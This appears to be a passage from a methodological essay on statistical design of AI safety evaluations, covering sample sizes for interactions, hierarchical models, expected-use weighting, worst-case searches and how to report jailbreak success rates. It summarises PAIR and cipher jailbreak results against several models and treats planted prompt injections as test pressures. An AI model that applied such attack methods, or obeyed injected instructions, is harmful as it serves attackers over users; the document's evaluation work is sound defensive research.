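Suppose an evaluator divides N runs equally among the four cells of two on/off pressures. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within a cell, which for pass/fail results is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.4 at a failure rate of 20%. A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference of differences, which combines four averages of N/4 runs each. Its standard error is

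√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

In a balanced two-by-two design, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect of the same size takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, its standard error must be halved again to give the same relative precision, which takes sixteen times as many runs in total. Gelman (2023) gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and treats half the size as a reasonable default.

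An effect has an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance threshold when it is 2.8 standard errors from zero. At a failure rate of about 20%, that requires these totals:

| Size of the effect | Runs for a main effect | Runs for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 125 | 500 |
| 10 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In a balanced design for eight pressures, you can estimate all eight main effects and all 28 pairwise interactions from the same runs. But if you test 28 pairs, one or two will probably cross the 5% threshold by luck. A threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires roughly twice as many runs as the last column lists.

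The factor of sixteen applies only if the interaction is half as large as the main effect. In a crossover, the interaction is always more than twice as large as the smaller main effect, so it is easier to detect than that effect. Sengupta reports half the difference of differences, which has the same standard error as a main effect. This doesn't make interactions easier to detect, because the effect being estimated is halved too.

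A test that is too small usually misses an interaction, and exaggerates the size of any it detects. Gelman considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect and an interaction half as large. The study has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too high. An evaluator who tests 28 pairs and publishes only the significant results would therefore publish mostly exaggerated estimates. Publishing all 28 estimates with their uncertainty avoids this.

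### Repeated runs and repeated requests

These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs on the same request tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the tutor's average failure rate is 20% and half the variance comes from differences between requests. With 200 runs on each of 50 requests, the standard error of the average is 4.0 points, but treating the 10,000 runs as independent would give 0.4 points. Spreading the same number of runs over 1,000 requests, with ten runs on each, reduces the standard error to 0.9 points.

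How much it helps to repeat questions depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating each question is enough to remove the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, but it reduces the uncertainty in generalised accuracy only up to a point, after which the evaluator needs more questions. Safety claims are nearly always about generalised accuracy, because users will ask questions that aren't in the test set.

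Repetition is still useful because it shows whether failures are spread across many questions or concentrated in a few. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models scored about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question, but varied more between questions, when solving word problems about tables than when judging whether arguments are valid. A pupil who keeps trying, like someone who repeats a jailbreak attempt, gains more when the failures are spread out.

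A single run per prompt can't distinguish these cases. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single runs also mix the effect of a prompt with the randomness of one reply, and so tend to exaggerate how much prompts matter.

The evaluator should run the same requests in every cell, so that differences in difficulty between requests mostly cancel out when the cells are compared. *AfriSyCo* (2026) did this in a two-by-two test of follow-up messages that name a false answer, using 1,415 cases and three wordings of the messages. The researchers averaged the effect over the three wordings for each case, then averaged over cases. The resulting uncertainty estimate accounts for the choice of cases but, as the paper acknowledges, not for how the effect might differ under other wordings. Three wordings are better than one, but too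 few to show how much wording matters.

A hierarchical model handles all of this in one analysis. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, fits one of the form

y ~ Bernoulli(logit⁻¹(μ_c + a_i + b_r))

where y is the outcome of one test, μ_c is the average log-odds in cell c, a_i is an adjustment for test item i, and b_r is an adjustment for trained model r. The adjustments come from bell curves whose widths the analysis estimates from the data. In the tutor's case, the items would be requests, and b could stand for the wording of a pressure.

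In this form, a request's adjustment is the same in every cell. If hostility worsens results on some requests and improves them on others, the statistical model needs another term that lets the effect of hostility vary by request. Without it, the interaction estimates will look too precise. Evaluators can also assume that the 28 pairwise interactions come from a single bell curve centred on zero, which pulls the noisiest estimates towards zero and counters the exaggeration that Gelman describes. Keller and colleagues recommend this family of models but note that it requires more assumptions than simple averages do.

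### Failure rates in expected use

To estimate the failure rate in use, the evaluator weights each cell by how often it occurs:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of conversations in cell c) × (failure rate in cell c)

Suppose the tutor's logs and tests give these invented figures:

| Cell | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 95.0% | 1% | 0.95 points |
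| Hostile tone only | 4.0% | 3% | 0.12 points |
| Injected instruction only | 0.9% | 20% | 0.18 points |
| Both | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 points |

The expected failure rate is 1.31%, while the unweighted average of the four cells is 21%. Using the average from a factorial experiment as the everyday failure rate would overstate it sixteenfold. Most failures come from the cell with neither pressure, so reducing its rate from 1% to 0.5% would prevent more failures than making the tutor immune to both pressures together.

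The weights have to come from counts of combinations, not from the frequencies of single pressures. In the table, 4.1% of conversations are hostile and 1.0% contain an injection. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.04% of conversations, less than half the actual share. Pressures often occur together because they share a cause, such as a deadline that makes pupils both rude and hurried.

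Weights from logs describe past users, so they are a poor guide to attackers and may become outdated when a product reaches a new group of users. If the evaluator keeps the failure rate for each combination, they can update the forecast with new weights without running new tests.

### Searching for the worst combination

An evaluator looking for the worst combination can use early results to choose which combinations to keep testing. One simple method is to run every candidate a few times, drop those that make the model fail least often, and run the rest more. Few of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested worked better than either technique alone, so dividing runs evenly among the candidates wastes most of the runs.

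Good starting points include the combinations that a fitted map predicts to be worst and those that an experienced attacker would try, plus some random ones in case both are wrong. Changing one pressure at a time and keeping each change that raises the failure rate takes fewer tests, but it misses pairs of pressures that work only together. In the design problems that Li simulated, the best strategy was adaptive and tested each candidate under a balanced set of outside conditions. For a language model, those conditions would be different requests and wordings, to avoid choosing a combination that works only on one request.

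The measured failure rate of the worst combination found will be too high, because the search favors combinations that failed often by chance as well as those that really cause more failures. Suppose all 256 combinations have a true failure rate of 20%, and the evaluator runs each one 20 times. The highest observed rate will average about 48%. Running each combination more times reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

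The evaluator should retest the winning combination on requests that the search never used, and report the retested rate even if it is disappointing. Repeating the original requests would correct for lucky replies, but not for having found a combination that happens to suit those requests.

A retested result is only a lower limit on the worst case, because another combination may be worse. A search with 20 runs per candidate will also often miss rare failures, since it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens 5% of the time.

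### Publishing more than the best result

Jailbreak studies often report the success rate of only one configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting three figures across all tested variants: the mean success rate under a stated distribution of variants, the success rate of the best single variant, and the union, which is the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeded. It also defines a sensitivity measure, (best − mean) / best, which is close to 0 when all variants perform alike and close to 1 when only a few work.

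They illustrate it on 100 harmful requests with two kinds of attack. One is PAIR, the older search method, run with three templates and one to three rounds of rewriting. The other teaches the target model a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher.

| Attack and target model | Variants | Mean | Best | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
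| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

For example, a defender who saw only the 17% in the last row would not know that the attack usually fails, or that some variant breaks 43% of the requests.

Both the mean and the sensitivity measure depend on which variants the researchers include. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the nine variants include attacks stopped after one or two rounds. When every template gets three rounds, the mean is 59.0% and the sensitivity measure falls from 0.425 to 0.145, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from giving some variants fewer rounds.

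Counting a request as broken if any of the three templates succeeds on it measures the effect of extra attempts as well as variety. After three rounds, the templates individually succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. If their successes were independent, that combined rate would be 93%. The 88% doesn't establish Maple and colleagues' suggestion that the templates break different kinds of request, because running the best template three times might have done as well.

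The best result can also mislead. The cipher attack's most successful variant on Mistral-7B leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't disguise the request. The six variants with this setting average 66%, and the 30 that change at least some letters average 6%. The 81% on this model therefore mostly reflects its tendency to answer undisguised requests. Publishing the rate for every variant, which is also part of the proposal, makes this visible.

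The same three figures work for combinations of pressures. The mean should weight each combination by how often it is expected to occur in use. The figure for the best combination should come from a retest. The union across combinations should be reported alongside the result of repeating a single combination the same number of times.

### An illustrative plan for 10,000 runs

The plan below shows how an evaluator might divide 10,000 runs among the three aims when testing the tutor under its eight pressures. The allocations are illustrative and assume short conversations and an average failure rate of about 20% in the mapping stage.

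| Stage | Runs | What the evaluator runs | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 500 | No pressure, each pressure alone and all eight together, on 50 requests | If almost no runs fail, or almost all do, change the requests or the scoring before going on |
| Map | 3,840 | The 64-cell design on 60 requests | Finish all the runs, whatever the early results |
| Follow-up | 1,600 | The four cells of each of the two largest interactions, with other pressures absent, on 200 new requests | Skip if no interaction stands out from the noise |
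| Search | 1,280 | 32 candidates on 20 requests, the worst 8 on 40 more, and the worst 4 on 80 more | Stop after the second round if no candidate beats the strongest single pressure |
| Retest | 780 | The worst combination and the strongest single pressure on 390 new requests | Finish all the runs and report the result |
| Expected use | 2,000 | Conversations sampled in proportion to real use | Finish all the runs, and add any that other stages saved |

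The evaluator can also use the pilot to check that the tutor reads the planted worksheet and that the judge's grades match those of human graders. Each pressure should have several wordings, assigned at random, in every later stage except the sample of real conversations.

In the mapping stage, the estimate of each pairwise interaction has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 7 points, or 10 points after correcting for all 28 tests. These figures are optimistic if the interaction varies a lot between requests, because there are only 60 requests. Stopping as soon as a pair looked significant would exaggerate its interaction, so the number of runs is fixed in advance.

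The follow-up separates the two largest pairwise interactions from the three-way interactions aliased with them, because a three-way interaction can't affect the results when its pressures are absent. With 800 runs for each pair, the follow-up can reliably confirm interactions of about 16 points or more, but smaller ones remain provisional.

If the true failure rate in use is 1.31%, the 2,000 conversations in the last stage will produce about 26 failures, which would put the estimated rate between roughly 0.9% and 1.9%. Only about two of those conversations would combine a hostile tone with an injection, so the evaluator would have to take the failure rate for that combination from the earlier stages.

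A team worried mainly about attackers could move most of the expected-use runs to the search and retest. A team deploying an agent that costs a dollar per run might reduce the map to 32 cells. Either team may run out of requests before it runs out of money. Not counting the real conversations, the plan needs 840 separate requests, about five times the 164 problems in Jadhav and colleagues' coding benchmark.
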